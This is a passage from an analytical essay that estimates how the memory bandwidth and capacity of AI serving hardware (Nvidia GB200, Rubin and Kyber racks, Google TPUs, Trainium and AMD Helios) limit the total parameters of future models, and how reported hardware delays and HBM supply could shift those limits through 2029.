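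*Nemotron 3 Ultra* also reports sudden jumps in the size of the signals passing through the early layers, which NVIDIA had not seen in its two smaller models of the same family. If this instability results from size, developers will have to solve it for a model with more than 400 times as many total parameters.

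## How memory in serving hardware limits total parameters

A developer that can train a 240T model still has to run it. If the model generates text too slowly or needs too many racks per user, the developer can't earn back the cost of training.

Slow output also slows reinforcement learning. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 21 minutes at 80 tokens per second and 83 minutes at 20. A developer that waits for each round of attempts before updating the model could fit about 6,200 rounds into three months at the higher speed and about 1,600 at the lower. Adding racks of the same kind allows more attempts to run in parallel but doesn't shorten each attempt.

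Nesov therefore calculates how many total parameters a model can have before a given type of hardware becomes too slow to run it.

### Why output speed depends on reading memory

Serving has two phases, prefill and decoding. During prefill, the system processes many tokens of the user's input at once. During decoding, it writes the answer, and each step needs a complete pass through the model. For each weight it reads from HBM, a decoding chip does only two operations per request. Chips do arithmetic so much faster than they read memory that the reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

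A system can serve many requests in a batch so that they share each read of the weights. In an MoE model, different requests in the batch use different experts, so the chips have to read almost all of the total parameters at each step.

Requests can't share KV caches in this way. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, say memory access is the main bottleneck in processing these caches. They report cache sizes of 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, both at 16 bits. Half the HBM in a GB200 rack could hold the caches for about 950 texts of 100,000 tokens with DeepSeek-V3, or about 130 with Llama 3.1 405B.

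Nesov's rule of giving half of HBM to weights and half to caches is meant to keep the cost per token low. When weights fill most of the memory, few requests share the work of reading them, so making room for more requests lowers the cost per token a lot. Once caches take up more memory than weights, reading the caches accounts for most of the cost, and making room for more requests helps much less. He therefore considers half the largest efficient share for weights.

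### Deriving the limit

Let T be the time a chip needs to read one full stack of HBM. A GB200 stack holds 24 GB and delivers 1 TB per second, so T is 24 milliseconds (ms). All the stacks in a rack are read in parallel, so reading the whole rack's memory also takes 24 ms. For Rubin, Nesov uses stacks of 36 GB at 2.75 TB per second, which gives 13 ms. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* lists 288 GB and 22 TB per second for the whole Rubin package, which gives the same result.

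If a model is too large for one system, the developer can split its layers across a pipeline of n systems and divide the requests into n groups. Each system works on a different group at any given time, so none is idle.

When a group reaches a system, the chips read all the weights there, which fill half of the memory and take T/2. They also read that group's caches, which are 1/n of the other half and take T/2n. Over the whole pipeline this adds up to

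time per pass = n × (T/2 + T/2n) = (n + 1)T/2

Nesov wants each user to get up to 80 tokens per second. At three tokens per pass, the gain he assumes from speculative decoding, a pass may take 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 ms, so

n + 1 ≤ 75 ms / T

For GB200, 75/24 is 3.1, which allows two racks with a total of 27.6 TB of HBM. Half of the HBM holds weights, and each parameter takes half a byte in FP4, so the limit in trillions of parameters equals the pipeline's HBM in terabytes. For GB200 that is 27.6T parameters, which Nesov rounds down to 27T. For Rubin, 75/13 is 5.8, which allows four racks with 83 TB of HBM, and so 83T parameters.

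| System | HBM per system | Read time (T) | Systems in pipeline | Maximum total parameters in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3T |
| H200 server | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1T |
| GB200 rack | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27T |
| GB300 rack | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20T |
| Rubin in Oberon racks | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83T |
| Rubin Ultra in Kyber racks | 110 TB | 12–13 ms | 4 | 442T |
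| Feynman, first year, eight linked Kyber racks | 590 TB | 16 ms | 3 | 1,700T |
| Feynman, second year, eight linked Kyber racks | 740 TB | 14 ms | 4 | 2,900T |

These figures are upper bounds. FP8 weights halve every figure, and the extra half bit in NVFP4 lowers them by about a tenth. The formula also leaves out network and computing time that doesn't overlap with reading memory. Nesov expects this to lower the real speed to perhaps 60 tokens per second. The Feynman rows depend on his guesses about chips that are years away. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, consider the plans for the eight-rack Feynman system highly likely to change.

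The GB300 rack has about 50% more memory than the GB200 rack but a lower limit on total parameters. Only one system in a pipeline works on a given request at a time, so a pass over the weights takes as long as one system would need to read the entire model, however many systems store it. GB300 reads memory no faster than GB200, and its larger caches take longer to read. The limit therefore depends more on a system's memory bandwidth than on its capacity. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that Rubin has the same capacity as GB300 but 2.8 times the bandwidth.

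In 2025, Nesov used a simpler rule, that a model could extend over a few scale-up systems of any type. This rule depends only on memory capacity, so it treats GB300 and Rubin racks alike. Nesov thought then that no 72-package Nvidia rack, Blackwell or Rubin, was well suited to models with tens of trillions of total parameters. Under the new formula, two Rubin racks can serve a 30T model at well over 80 tokens per second, so serving a model of that size doesn't require Rubin Ultra.

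### What the limit explains

The next table compares the total parameters suited to each year's compute and data, on Nesov's assumptions, with the limit for the hardware he expects to be in wide use. Sparsity is 8x through 2027 and 30x from 2028.

| Year | Model called for | Hardware limit in FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.4T | 1.3T |
| 2024 | 4.2T | 1.3T |
| 2025 | 7.2T | 27T |
| 2026 | 10T | 27T |
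| 2027 | 30T | 83T |
| 2028 | 240T | 442T |
| 2029 | 650T | 1,700T |
| 2031 | 1,400T | 2,900T |

In 2024, the compute-optimal model for the available training compute would have had about 530B active parameters, so it would have been three times too large for a pair of H100 servers. Developers had to train something smaller or accept slow and expensive output. Nesov thinks this kept the models of 2024 below their compute-optimal size. His explanation is plausible but hard to check, because developers don't publish their models' sizes and also had commercial reasons to want small models. GPT-4, rumoured to have 1.8T parameters, was already somewhat over the limit in 2023, but speed mattered less before models were trained to reason at length.

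The limit also leads him to keep sparsity near 8x for another year in his 2027 forecast. At 30x, a model sized to that year's compute would have 96T total parameters, too many for four Rubin racks to serve at his target speed.

Extra total parameters add little to the cost of a token until a model gets close to the limit, so Nesov expects developers to use much of the available room. He thinks models can exceed the limit, but costs then rise quickly. He guesses that doubling a model's size could triple the cost of serving it if the larger version no longer fits the hardware.

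### How much the limit moves

A developer that accepts slower output can serve a much larger model. At 40 tokens per second, a pass may take 75 ms, which allows a model of 69T parameters on five GB200 racks or 207T on ten Rubin racks. Each rack still has room for the same number of requests, so halving the speed halves the rack's output and doubles the cost of each token. Some customers might pay that for difficult work, but reinforcement learning would also take twice as long.

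Nesov's assumption of a threefold gain from speculative decoding may be too optimistic. Patel and colleagues write that it usually increases output by 1.5 to 2 tokens per step. If they mean extra tokens on top of the usual one, a threefold gain is at the top of their range. If they mean the total, two tokens per step would allow only one GB200 rack, with 14T parameters, or two Rubin racks, with 41T.

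Smaller number formats raise the limit. Rubin chips can store each weight as a 3-bit index into a short table of values, which takes 3.125 bits per weight including the table. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that this format would reduce Kimi K3's weights from about 1.5 TB to 1.1 TB. Using it in Nesov's formula would raise the limit for Rubin from 83T to 106T, enough for the 96T model he ruled out for 2027. But 512 weights must share one table, whereas NVFP4 uses a separate scale for every 16 weights, and the effect on a large model's quality is unknown.

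The 442T limit for Rubin Ultra already looks too high. In March 2026, Nvidia presented the chip with four compute dies and 16 stacks of HBM, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack*. In July, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had cancelled this version and kept only a two-die version, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year*. Nvidia denies that the Kyber rack is delayed, according to Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*.

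The memory capacity may also shrink. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) says that Nvidia is considering stacks of 8 memory dies instead of 12, and the older HBM4 instead of HBM4E. Nvidia had not settled the design by August.

The table applies Nesov's formula to these options, assuming that a two-die chip has eight stacks.

| Rubin Ultra version | HBM per Kyber rack | Read time | Racks in pipeline | Limit in FP4 |
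|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four dies, 12-high HBM4E | 110 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 442T |
| Two dies, 12-high HBM4E | 55 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 221T |
| Two dies, 8-high HBM4E | 37 TB | 9 ms | 7 | 258T |
| Two dies, 12-high HBM4 | 41 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 166T |
| Two dies, 8-high HBM4 | 28 TB | 9 ms | 7 | 194T |

A shorter stack holds less but takes less time to read, so more racks can join the pipeline, and the limit doesn't fall. The number of stacks matters more than their height. With two-die chips, Nesov's 240T model of 2028 fits in only one of the four cases, and barely. If Nvidia sells the chips in 72-package Oberon racks instead, every limit in the table halves and the model fits in none of the two-die cases. The developer would then have to use less sparsity or accept slower output. Memory could still limit total parameters in 2028, although Nesov expects training compute to be the tighter constraint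 by then.

### Measured speeds in 2026

Ibarra and colleagues compared three Nvidia racks running DeepSeek R1, which has 671B total parameters. They measured the GB200 and GB300 racks themselves. The Rubin results, which they had not verified, came from the cloud company CoreWeave, which used an engineering sample.

GB200 could serve the model at no more than 250 tokens per second per user and GB300 at no more than 300, while Rubin still worked at 350. Rubin produced about twice as much output per megawatt as GB300 at speeds up to about 100 tokens per second, and about four times as much at around 200. These gains are similar in size to Rubin's 2.8-fold increase in bandwidth, although its faster arithmetic and newer links also contribute.

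The results also suggest how much time Nesov's formula leaves out. At 250 tokens per second, with two or three tokens per pass, a pass takes 8 to 12 ms. Reading R1's weights in FP4 takes 0.6 ms if all 72 GB200 packages share the work, or 5 ms if only eight do. Everything other than reading the weights therefore takes roughly 3 to 11 ms. Caches account for little of this time, because the test used short texts of about 8,000 tokens and a system running at its top speed serves few users at once.

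A larger model probably has more layers and more of this overhead. Subtracting 10 ms from Nesov's 37.5 ms would leave enough time for one GB200 rack, with 14T parameters, or three Rubin racks, with 62T. The 10T model of 2026 and the 30T model of 2027 would still fit.

No public test covers a model with tens of trillions of parameters. Ibarra and colleagues think Rubin's memory would be a greater advantage with models larger than R1.

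### Spreading experts across systems

Nesov assumes that all the experts in a layer are in the same scale-up system, but DeepSeek spread DeepSeek-V3's experts over many servers and sent tokens between servers at every layer. The model's 671B parameters take 671 GB in FP8, slightly more than the 640 GB in an eight-chip server. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), one decoding unit used 144 H800 chips in 18 servers. Each chip held two routed experts and a copy of the expert that all tokens use.

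With this arrangement, chips in all the servers read their part of a layer at the same time, so memory bandwidth grows with the number of servers and the network becomes the limit. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek calculated how fast the network would let V3 run. They assumed that each chip handles 32 tokens at a time and that each token's data, about 7,000 numbers, goes to nine experts and back. At 50 GB per second, this takes 121 microseconds. The system alternates between two batches, so each layer takes twice that, and 61 layers take 14.8 ms. This limits the speed to 67 tokens per second, before any gain from speculative decoding. With the 900 GB per second available inside a GB200 rack, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second, which the team had not tested.

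DeepSeek-V3 would therefore meet Nesov's 37.5 ms limit even on a slow network. Nesov doubts that much larger models could, because the data sent for each token grows with the model. A rough extension of the DeepSeek calculation supports his doubt for older hardware. If the data grows with the square root of active parameters and nothing else changes, the exchanges take 87 ms per pass for his 2026 model and 216 ms for his 2028 model.

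Networks are also getting faster. NVIDIA lists up to 1,600 gigabits per second per chip for Rubin's network cards, four times the rate in the DeepSeek calculation. At that rate, the times would fall to 22 ms for the 2026 model and 54 ms for the 2028 model. The 2026 model would then fit within the limit, and the 2028 model would run at about 56 tokens per second with the threefold gain. Keeping traffic inside a rack would make both models faster.

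Network delays would slow serving, because data crosses the network twice per layer. In a model with 100 layers, an extra 50 microseconds per crossing adds 10 ms to each pass. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes handling uneven demand for experts by keeping duplicate copies of the busiest ones, which takes extra memory.

Nesov's requirement that experts stay within one system is probably too strict for Rubin hardware. In reply to a comment on this point, he agreed that spreading experts more widely might work for models above his limit, but doubted that it would keep both speed and cost acceptable. He also thinks developers would gain little from it after 2028, when sparsity would already be high.

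### Separating attention from experts, and chips with faster memory

A model's layers alternate between attention, which looks up earlier text in the KV cache, and the experts, which need only the current token's data. A developer can put these two parts on different chips. The attention chips can then use all their memory for caches and serve more requests, which gives each expert more tokens to process at a time. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) reports that a decoding unit for the Step-3 model needs 32 GPUs with this method, compared with 320 for DeepSeek-V3.

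The method can make serving cheaper, but it raises Nesov's limit only modestly if the experts remain in a pipeline. Even if attention took no time, the expert chips would have 37.5 ms to read the weights. In that time one GB200 rack can read 21.6 TB, or 43T parameters in FP4, and one Rubin rack can read about 59 TB, or 119T. These are about one and a half times Nesov's figures. To raise the limit much further, several racks would have to read parts of the same layer at once, and the traffic between them would again be the constraint.

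Nvidia now sells a rack, the Groq 3 LPX, designed for this division of labour. Rubin chips handle attention while the rack's chips, called LPUs, run the experts. LPUs keep data in SRAM, a type of memory on the processor itself. SRAM takes up a lot of space, so each LPU has only 500 MB of it, but reads it at 150 TB per second, almost seven times the bandwidth of a Rubin package's HBM.

According to CRN, a rack of 256 LPUs has 128 GB of SRAM, enough for 128B parameters in FP8. Nesov's 10T model would fill 78 such racks, and a 30T model more than 230. CRN reports that customers can connect more than 1,000 LPUs, which is only about four racks. NVIDIA advertises the system for trillion-parameter models, but even a 1T model would need eight racks in FP8.

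In August 2026, NVIDIA reported running Gemma 4 31B on LPX at 3,400 tokens per second with texts of 100,000 tokens. Gemma 4 31B has less than 1/300 as many parameters as Nesov's 2026 model.

LPX could help very large models by running the small draft model for speculative decoding. Patel and colleagues put such drafting components at tens of gigabytes, and the rack has additional ordinary memory for them. Faster and better drafts would let the main model produce more tokens per pass, which would raise Nesov's limit without storing any of the large model in SRAM.

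### Google's TPU pods

Google's Ironwood chip has the same amount of HBM as a GB200 package and about 10% less bandwidth, but Google can connect far more Ironwood chips together. Nesov counts 50 TB of HBM in a group of 256 chips. A full pod of 9,216 chips has about 1,800 TB. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) report in *TPUv7* that Google supports groups, or slices, of up to 2,048 chips for its customers, with close to 400 TB.

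If memory were the only limit, a 256-chip Ironwood slice could serve a 50T model in FP4 at Nesov's target speed, and a 2,048-chip slice could serve a model of nearly 400T. But the formula assumes that all the chips in a system can exchange data quickly. In an Nvidia rack, switches connect every chip to every other. Ironwood chips form a torus, a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, and each chip connects directly to only six neighbours. Data for a distant chip has to pass through other chips and takes up bandwidth on their links.

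This affects MoE models most, because a token may need experts anywhere in the slice. Each optical link carries 800 gigabits, or 100 GB, per second. If every chip sends equal amounts to all the others, simple routing allows about 200 GB per second per chip in a 64-chip cube, 100 in a slice of 8 by 8 by 4 chips, and 50 in a slice of 8 by 16 by 16. The largest slice therefore gets no more bandwidth per chip than the 50 GB per second network card in the DeepSeek calculation provides, and even the 64-chip cube gets less than a quarter of the bandwidth per chip in a GB200 rack.

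For the 30T model, with 3.8T active parameters, the same rough scaling gives 75 ms of data exchange per pass on a 256-chip slice. At three tokens per pass, that is about 40 tokens per second, half of Nesov's target.

Google can avoid some of this traffic by putting each layer's experts on neighbouring chips, or by restricting each token to experts in a small area of the grid, much as DeepSeek limited each token to four servers during V3's training. TPUs also pass messages between chips with less delay than Blackwell GPUs do, according to Ibarra and colleagues. In July 2026, Ibarra's group expected Google to submit Ironwood results to the group's public benchmark within a couple of months.

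Nesov has suggested that the largest model a TPU pod can serve about as efficiently as a 6T model may be well below 100T total parameters. This limit would still allow the 30T model, but it is far below what the pod's memory could hold.

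## When systems with enough memory will be built

Nesov's 240T model for 2028 would run well on Kyber racks as Nvidia first planned them, but on the racks Nvidia sells now it would run at most at half his target speed. How soon a developer could offer such a model to all its users therefore depends on when enough Kyber racks, or other systems with similar memory, are built and installed.

### Nvidia's names for its racks

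Articles from 2025 and 2026 use the same names for different Nvidia systems. In 2025 Nvidia named its racks by the number of compute dies. The Kyber rack, which was to hold 144 packages with four dies each, was called "NVL576", and the Rubin rack, with 72 packages of two dies each, was called "NVL144". TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* uses these older names. In 2026 Nvidia went back to counting packages, and Patel and colleagues list the resulting names.

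| System | Packages | Name in 2025 | Name in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Oberon rack with Rubin | 72 | NVL144 | NVL72 |
| One Kyber rack with Rubin Ultra | 144 | NVL576 | NVL144 |
| Two linked Kyber racks | 288 | – | NVL288 |
| Eight linked Oberon racks with Rubin Ultra | 576 | – | NVL576 |
| Eight linked Kyber racks with Feynman | 1,152 | – | NVL1152 |

The eight-rack system now called NVL576 matters much less for Nesov's dates than the single Kyber rack, because Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to build it only in small numbers for testing.

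Lockwood notes that Nvidia's 2025 slides gave the Kyber rack 150 TB of memory in one place and 365 TB in another. The lower figure fits 144 packages with about 1 TB of HBM each. The higher figure probably includes the processors' ordinary memory.

### How long GB200 took

Nvidia announced the GB200 rack in March 2024. Nesov dates the first racks to 2024 and the first gigawatt-scale installations to 2026, which fits Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2 and Abilene. In *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, Nesov expected the GB200 and GB300 buildout to be complete in 2026 at the scale a flagship model needs.

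Nesov doesn't think anything in particular went wrong with GB200. A datacenter needs chips, racks, cooling, power equipment and buildings, and the factories and construction crews that supply them have limited capacity. They take months, or as long as two years, to produce the parts for one hardware generation, so the first fifth of the systems is ready well before most of the rest. A design that is harder to build delays the first systems, but there is still a wait between them and most of the others.

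If other racks take as long as GB200, their buildout comes about two years after the first shipments.

| Rack | First shipments | Buildout at GB200's pace |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 | Late 2024 | 2026 |
| Rubin in Oberon racks | August to October 2026 | 2028 |
| Rubin Ultra in Kyber racks, Nvidia's 2025 plan | Second half of 2027 | 2029 |
| Rubin Ultra in Kyber racks, SemiAnalysis's date | 2028 | 2030 |

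The third row matches Nesov's 2025 forecast for Kyber, although he thought urgency and a long time to prepare might bring the date forward to late 2028. His 2026 forecast is more optimistic because he sizes the 2028 model for Kyber racks.

One generation is little evidence for a general rule. GB200 was also Nvidia's first rack-scale system of this size, and suppliers had to learn how to build it.

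### Rubin in 2026 and 2027

Rubin uses the Oberon rack that suppliers already know. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), the large cloud companies put their first Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time that Grace Blackwell took. This saves only about a month out of a lag of two years, but it suggests that Rubin has fewer early problems. Observer reports that Rubin racks are already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud.

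Nvidia earned nearly $20 billion from Rubin between August and October, about 19% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for the quarter, so most of what its customers received was still older hardware.

Reports from Taiwan are less favourable. UDN's *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈* describes industry talk in November that a shortage of HBM4, the memory Rubin uses, has delayed Rubin's high-volume production from the end of 2026 to the first half of 2027. GB300 remains the main product in the meantime. Rubin sales of $20 billion show that Nvidia is already shipping it in quantity, but not that it is shipping as much as it planned. On the November earnings call, interim chief executive Colette Kress expected Rubin to help raise total revenue to about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. Nvidia could reach that figure with somewhat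 fewer Rubin racks by selling more GB300 racks.

GB300 systems are also scarce. eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays*, citing the Taiwanese newspaper China Times, gives waits of 14 to 26 weeks for GB300 systems and 26 to 40 weeks for B300 servers. A company that ordered GB300 systems in late November would receive them between March and late May 2027. These waits apply to new orders, and the largest developers mostly depend on contracts they signed long ago.

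A slow start for Rubin would barely affect the models of 2027. Nesov's model for that year has 30T total parameters, slightly more than his limit of 27T for two GB200 racks at 80 tokens per second. By the same formula, three GB200 racks could serve it at about 62 tokens per second. GB200 racks would not be an adequate fallback for the 240T model of 2028.

### The Kyber delay

In March 2025 Nvidia scheduled its Kyber rack for the second half of 2027. A year later it showed a tray of Rubin Ultra chips for the rack, with four compute dies and 1 TB of memory per package. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray* still gave 2027 as the date. Patel and colleagues counted 36 trays of four packages in the rack, compared with 72 trays of two in the first prototype, and they expected further changes before Rubin Ultra went on sale.

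On 5 July 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote on X that Kyber had been delayed by more than 12 months, to 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) describes the midplane, the large circuit board responsible for the delay.

In current racks, thousands of copper cables connect the chips to the switches. Kyber has twice as many packages, and wiring it the same way would take more than 20,000 cables, so Nvidia chose to put the wiring into one rigid board. The compute trays plug into the front and the switch trays into the back, and every signal between two chips in the rack passes through the board. Trade analyses cited by Tom's Hardware describe three 26-layer boards laminated into a single 78-layer board with an area of nearly a square metre. Its copper lines are at most 25 micrometres apart, and their electrical resistance to fast signals has to stay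 within 5% of the design value across the whole board. Signals weaken as layers are added, so a board that looks sound may still fail at full speed.

Nvidia had a substitute, NVL72x2, which joined two Oberon racks back to back with copper links and would also have given customers 144 packages in one scale-up system. The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* reports that cloud companies objected to its "odd design and heavy operational burden", and that Nvidia cancelled it. SemiAnalysis expects the eight-rack NVL576 to slip too, or to ship in very small numbers, because the optical links between its racks are immature. If this is right, the largest Rubin Ultra system that customers can buy in quantity in 2027 will have 72 packages, the same as today.

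Nvidia told Tom's Hardware only "Our roadmap is intact", and didn't say whether it meant the original roadmap or a revised one. According to Tu, supply-chain sources in Taiwan thought a delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap. These sources don't contradict SemiAnalysis, because the chips could well be on time even if the rack is a year late.

Nvidia's later statements add little. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, reports that on 15 July Jensen Huang, then chief executive, promised "giant amounts" of Rubin systems but did not address the reported delay. Days after Huang resigned in November, Kress said that the roadmap was "on track", but the press accounts of her remarks give no date for Kyber.

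Kyber is more likely than not to slip into 2028. SemiAnalysis gave a specific technical reason for the delay, and Nvidia has not publicly confirmed that Kyber will ship in 2027, despite several chances to do so. The news articles all rely on the same SemiAnalysis thread, so the number of articles doesn't make the delay more certain. The length of the delay is less certain, since a supplier might solve the manufacturing problem sooner than SemiAnalysis expects, or fail to solve it at all.

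### Less memory in each rack

Rubin Ultra's specification has also shrunk. The chip Nvidia showed in March had 16 stacks of HBM4E, the successor to HBM4. Each stack was to have 16 memory dies and hold 64 GB, for a total of 1,024 GB per package and 147 TB across 144 packages.

Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design/Spec Issues As Per Rumors* reports two rumored cuts. Nvidia is said to have reduced each memory stack from 16 dies to 12 because of low manufacturing yields at Micron and SK Hynix. This lowers the package's memory to 768 GB and the rack's to 110 TB, the figure Nesov uses. The other cut, from four compute dies per package to two, is meant to keep very large packages from warping during manufacture. It would also halve the stacks per package from 16 to eight, leaving the rack with 55 TB.

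Mujtaba expects Nvidia to keep the original performance by mounting four of the smaller packages in each tray, in a "2+2" arrangement. But the March rack already had four packages in each of its 36 trays, for a total of 144. To get back to 110 TB, Nvidia would need eight of the two-die packages in each tray, or twice as many trays. Mujtaba's article is based on rumours, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed either cut.

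If Kyber is late and Rubin Ultra goes into Oberon racks, a rack of 72 two-die packages with 12-high HBM4E stacks would hold about 28 TB, compared with about 20 TB for the Rubin rack. By the formula for serving speed, the largest suitable model would have between 83T and 129T total parameters, depending on which memory Nvidia chooses, compared with 83T for Rubin.

### Memory supply

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all HBM. By Nesov's power estimates, a gigawatt of GB200 racks contains roughly 3 to 4 million HBM stacks. He expects the leading companies to each grow from 4 to 10 GW in 2027, which would require about 20 million more stacks per company if they used the same hardware.

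SK Hynix's chief executive expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, and Nvidia seems to be planning for a long one. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter ending in July, then to $390 billion by October. The second increase came mainly from memory contracts that run for several years. About $203 billion of the total falls due in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, and $92 billion the year after. Kress also said that Nvidia might pay suppliers in advance to help them expand. Contracts like these protect Nvidia's customers better than the customers of smaller chip designers, which may have to take whatever memory is left.

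The size of model a system can serve depends on the speed of its memory as well as the quantity. Micron has announced volume production of HBM4 for Rubin at up to 2.8 TB per second per stack. Mujtaba reports that faulty base dies, the bottom layer of each stack, have made it hard to reach the highest speeds. A modest shortfall would not change Nesov's limit for Rubin, because four racks can still serve an 83T model at his target speed if each stack delivers at least 2.4 TB per second. At lower memory speeds, only three racks can share the model, and the limit falls to 62T.

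No product uses HBM4E yet. Nvidia and AMD both plan to use it in 2027, so they will compete for the early output. TrendForce reports that Nvidia is considering keeping HBM4 or using shorter stacks, which could reduce that competition. A stack of 8 dies needs a third less memory silicon than a stack of 12, so the same output would make 50% more stacks. This is a fairly easy way to save memory when serving very large models, since a shorter stack also takes less time to read, but it leaves less room in each rack for the caches of long texts.

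### Systems from Google, Amazon and AMD

Nvidia's schedule limits only the developers that depend on Nvidia. The table lists the main alternatives, with memory figures from their makers. The third column applies Nesov's formula for 80 tokens per second in FP4. The formula ignores the network between the chips, which probably sets a much lower limit for large TPU systems.

| System | HBM | Largest model, from memory alone | First systems | Leading developers with access |
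|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium 2, 64 chips | 6 TB | 6T | Late 2024 | Anthropic |
| Amazon Trainium 3, 144 chips | 21 TB | 21T | Late 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Google Ironwood, 256 chips | 50 TB | 50T | Late 2025 | Google, Anthropic |
| Google TPU 8i, 1,152 chips | 330 TB | 330T | Planned for late 2026 | Google, probably Anthropic |
| AMD Helios, 72 chips | 31 TB | 62T | Planned for late 2026 | OpenAI, Meta |

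Google is in the best position because it designs its own chips, uses them for its own models and doesn't have to announce them early for outside buyers. Nesov expected Google to build Ironwood at gigawatt scale during 2026, for itself and for Anthropic. The eighth generation of TPUs includes the TPU 8i, a chip made for serving. A full TPU 8i pod has six times the memory of a 256-chip Ironwood slice and a network with fewer steps between distant chips. No public test has shown whether that network is good enough to use most of the pod's memory for one model. If it is, Google could serve a 240T model without waiting for Nvidia.

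Anthropic has the widest choice of hardware, with contracts for Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips. Its older Trainium 2 systems have too little memory for the 10T model that Nesov attributes to Anthropic, whose weights alone take 5 TB in FP4. Trainium 3 can hold that model comfortably but not the 30T model of 2027, so Anthropic needs TPUs or Nvidia racks for larger models. Much of its TPU capacity arrives only between 2027 and 2031.

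OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy 6 GW of AMD chips over several years, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. Meta made a similar agreement in early 2026. AMD's Helios rack has about 50% more memory than a Rubin rack but reads it more slowly, so it suits slightly smaller models. The racks add to both companies' total capacity but don't increase the size of model they can serve.

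AMD's next chip, the MI500, could do more. Mujtaba reports that it will launch in the second half of 2027 with four compute dies and 12-high HBM4E stacks, similar to the Rubin Ultra chip that Nvidia has reportedly given up. According to The Next Web, SemiAnalysis thinks the Kyber delay gives AMD and Google an opportunity. But if the MI500 launches on time and takes as long to build out as GB200 did, customers won't have most of their systems until 2029.

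xAI has no comparable contract with another chip maker and is the most exposed to Nvidia's schedule. Google could change this for any of these companies by selling them TPUs in large numbers. Observer reports that sales of TPU systems contributed to Google Cloud's 103% revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026, so Google is evidently willing to supply outsiders. Whether it would supply gigawatts to a direct competitor other than Anthropic, in which it has a large investment, is a commercial decision that outsiders can't predict.

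### What a one-year slip does to model size

A late rack would not necessarily reduce training compute, because Nvidia can put Rubin and Rubin Ultra chips in Oberon racks, and training can spread over many racks without much loss. A developer that relies on Nvidia could still have Nesov's 2e28 FLOPs for its 2028 model, but it would have to serve the model on racks that suit at most 83T total parameters with Rubin, or between 83T and 129T with Rubin Ultra, instead of 442T.

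The simplest response is to keep sparsity at 8x. With unlimited data, the compute-optimal model would then have 5.3T active parameters and train on about 630T tokens, which is 3.2 times the 200T unique tokens available. Splitting this shortfall equally between repeating data and enlarging the model multiplies the active parameters by 1.8, giving 9.4T active and 75T total. The table compares this model with Nesov's model for Kyber and a model for Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks with 12-high HBM4E. The third row uses a ratio interpolated between Nesov's values for 8x and 30x.

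| Hardware for serving | Sparsity | Active | Total | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber racks as planned in March 2026 | 30x | 7.9T | 240T | 2.1 |
| Rubin racks only | 8x | 9.4T | 75T | 1.8 |
| Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks | 12x | 8.9T | 110T | 1.9 |

With only Rubin racks, the delay would cut total parameters by more than two thirds and raise both active parameters and the arithmetic per token by about a fifth.

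The less sparse model would be moderately worse. Nesov estimates that using 8x sparsity instead of 30x would reduce the developer's effective compute by at most half. In his series, pretraining compute grows three- to fourfold a year at this point, so a loss of half equals about half a year of growth. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because sparse models need more tokens and data would be scarce.

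A longer delay would be worse. If Kyber ships in 2028 and follows GB200's pace, most of the racks will arrive in 2030, too late for the 2029 model. With 8e28 FLOPs and 8x sparsity, that model would have 26T active and 210T total parameters, well over the limit for Rubin. The developer could serve it on ten Rubin racks at about 40 tokens per second, half of Nesov's target. To reach the target, the developer would have to reduce sparsity to about 3x, with roughly 30T active and 83T total parameters, and could lose up to about 70% of the model's effective compute. That model would have more active parameters than Nesov forecasts, but it would cost more per token and perform worse.

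Nvidia's next chip, Feynman, is planned for 2028, according to UDN, and Nvidia intends to offer it in both Oberon and Kyber racks. By Nesov's guesses about the first version of the chip, an Oberon rack of 72 packages would hold about 37 TB, and three such racks could serve a model of about 110T. Even with Feynman, a developer that wants a much larger model on Nvidia hardware would need Kyber racks.

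## Whether developers will choose models this large

A developer with enough chips, data and memory for a very large model can still train a smaller one. OpenAI probably did so in 2025, when it followed GPT-4.5 with a GPT-5 that used less training compute. Anthropic has disclosed that most Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOPs each to train, under a tenth of what Nesov assumes for the largest runs behind that year's models.

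### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

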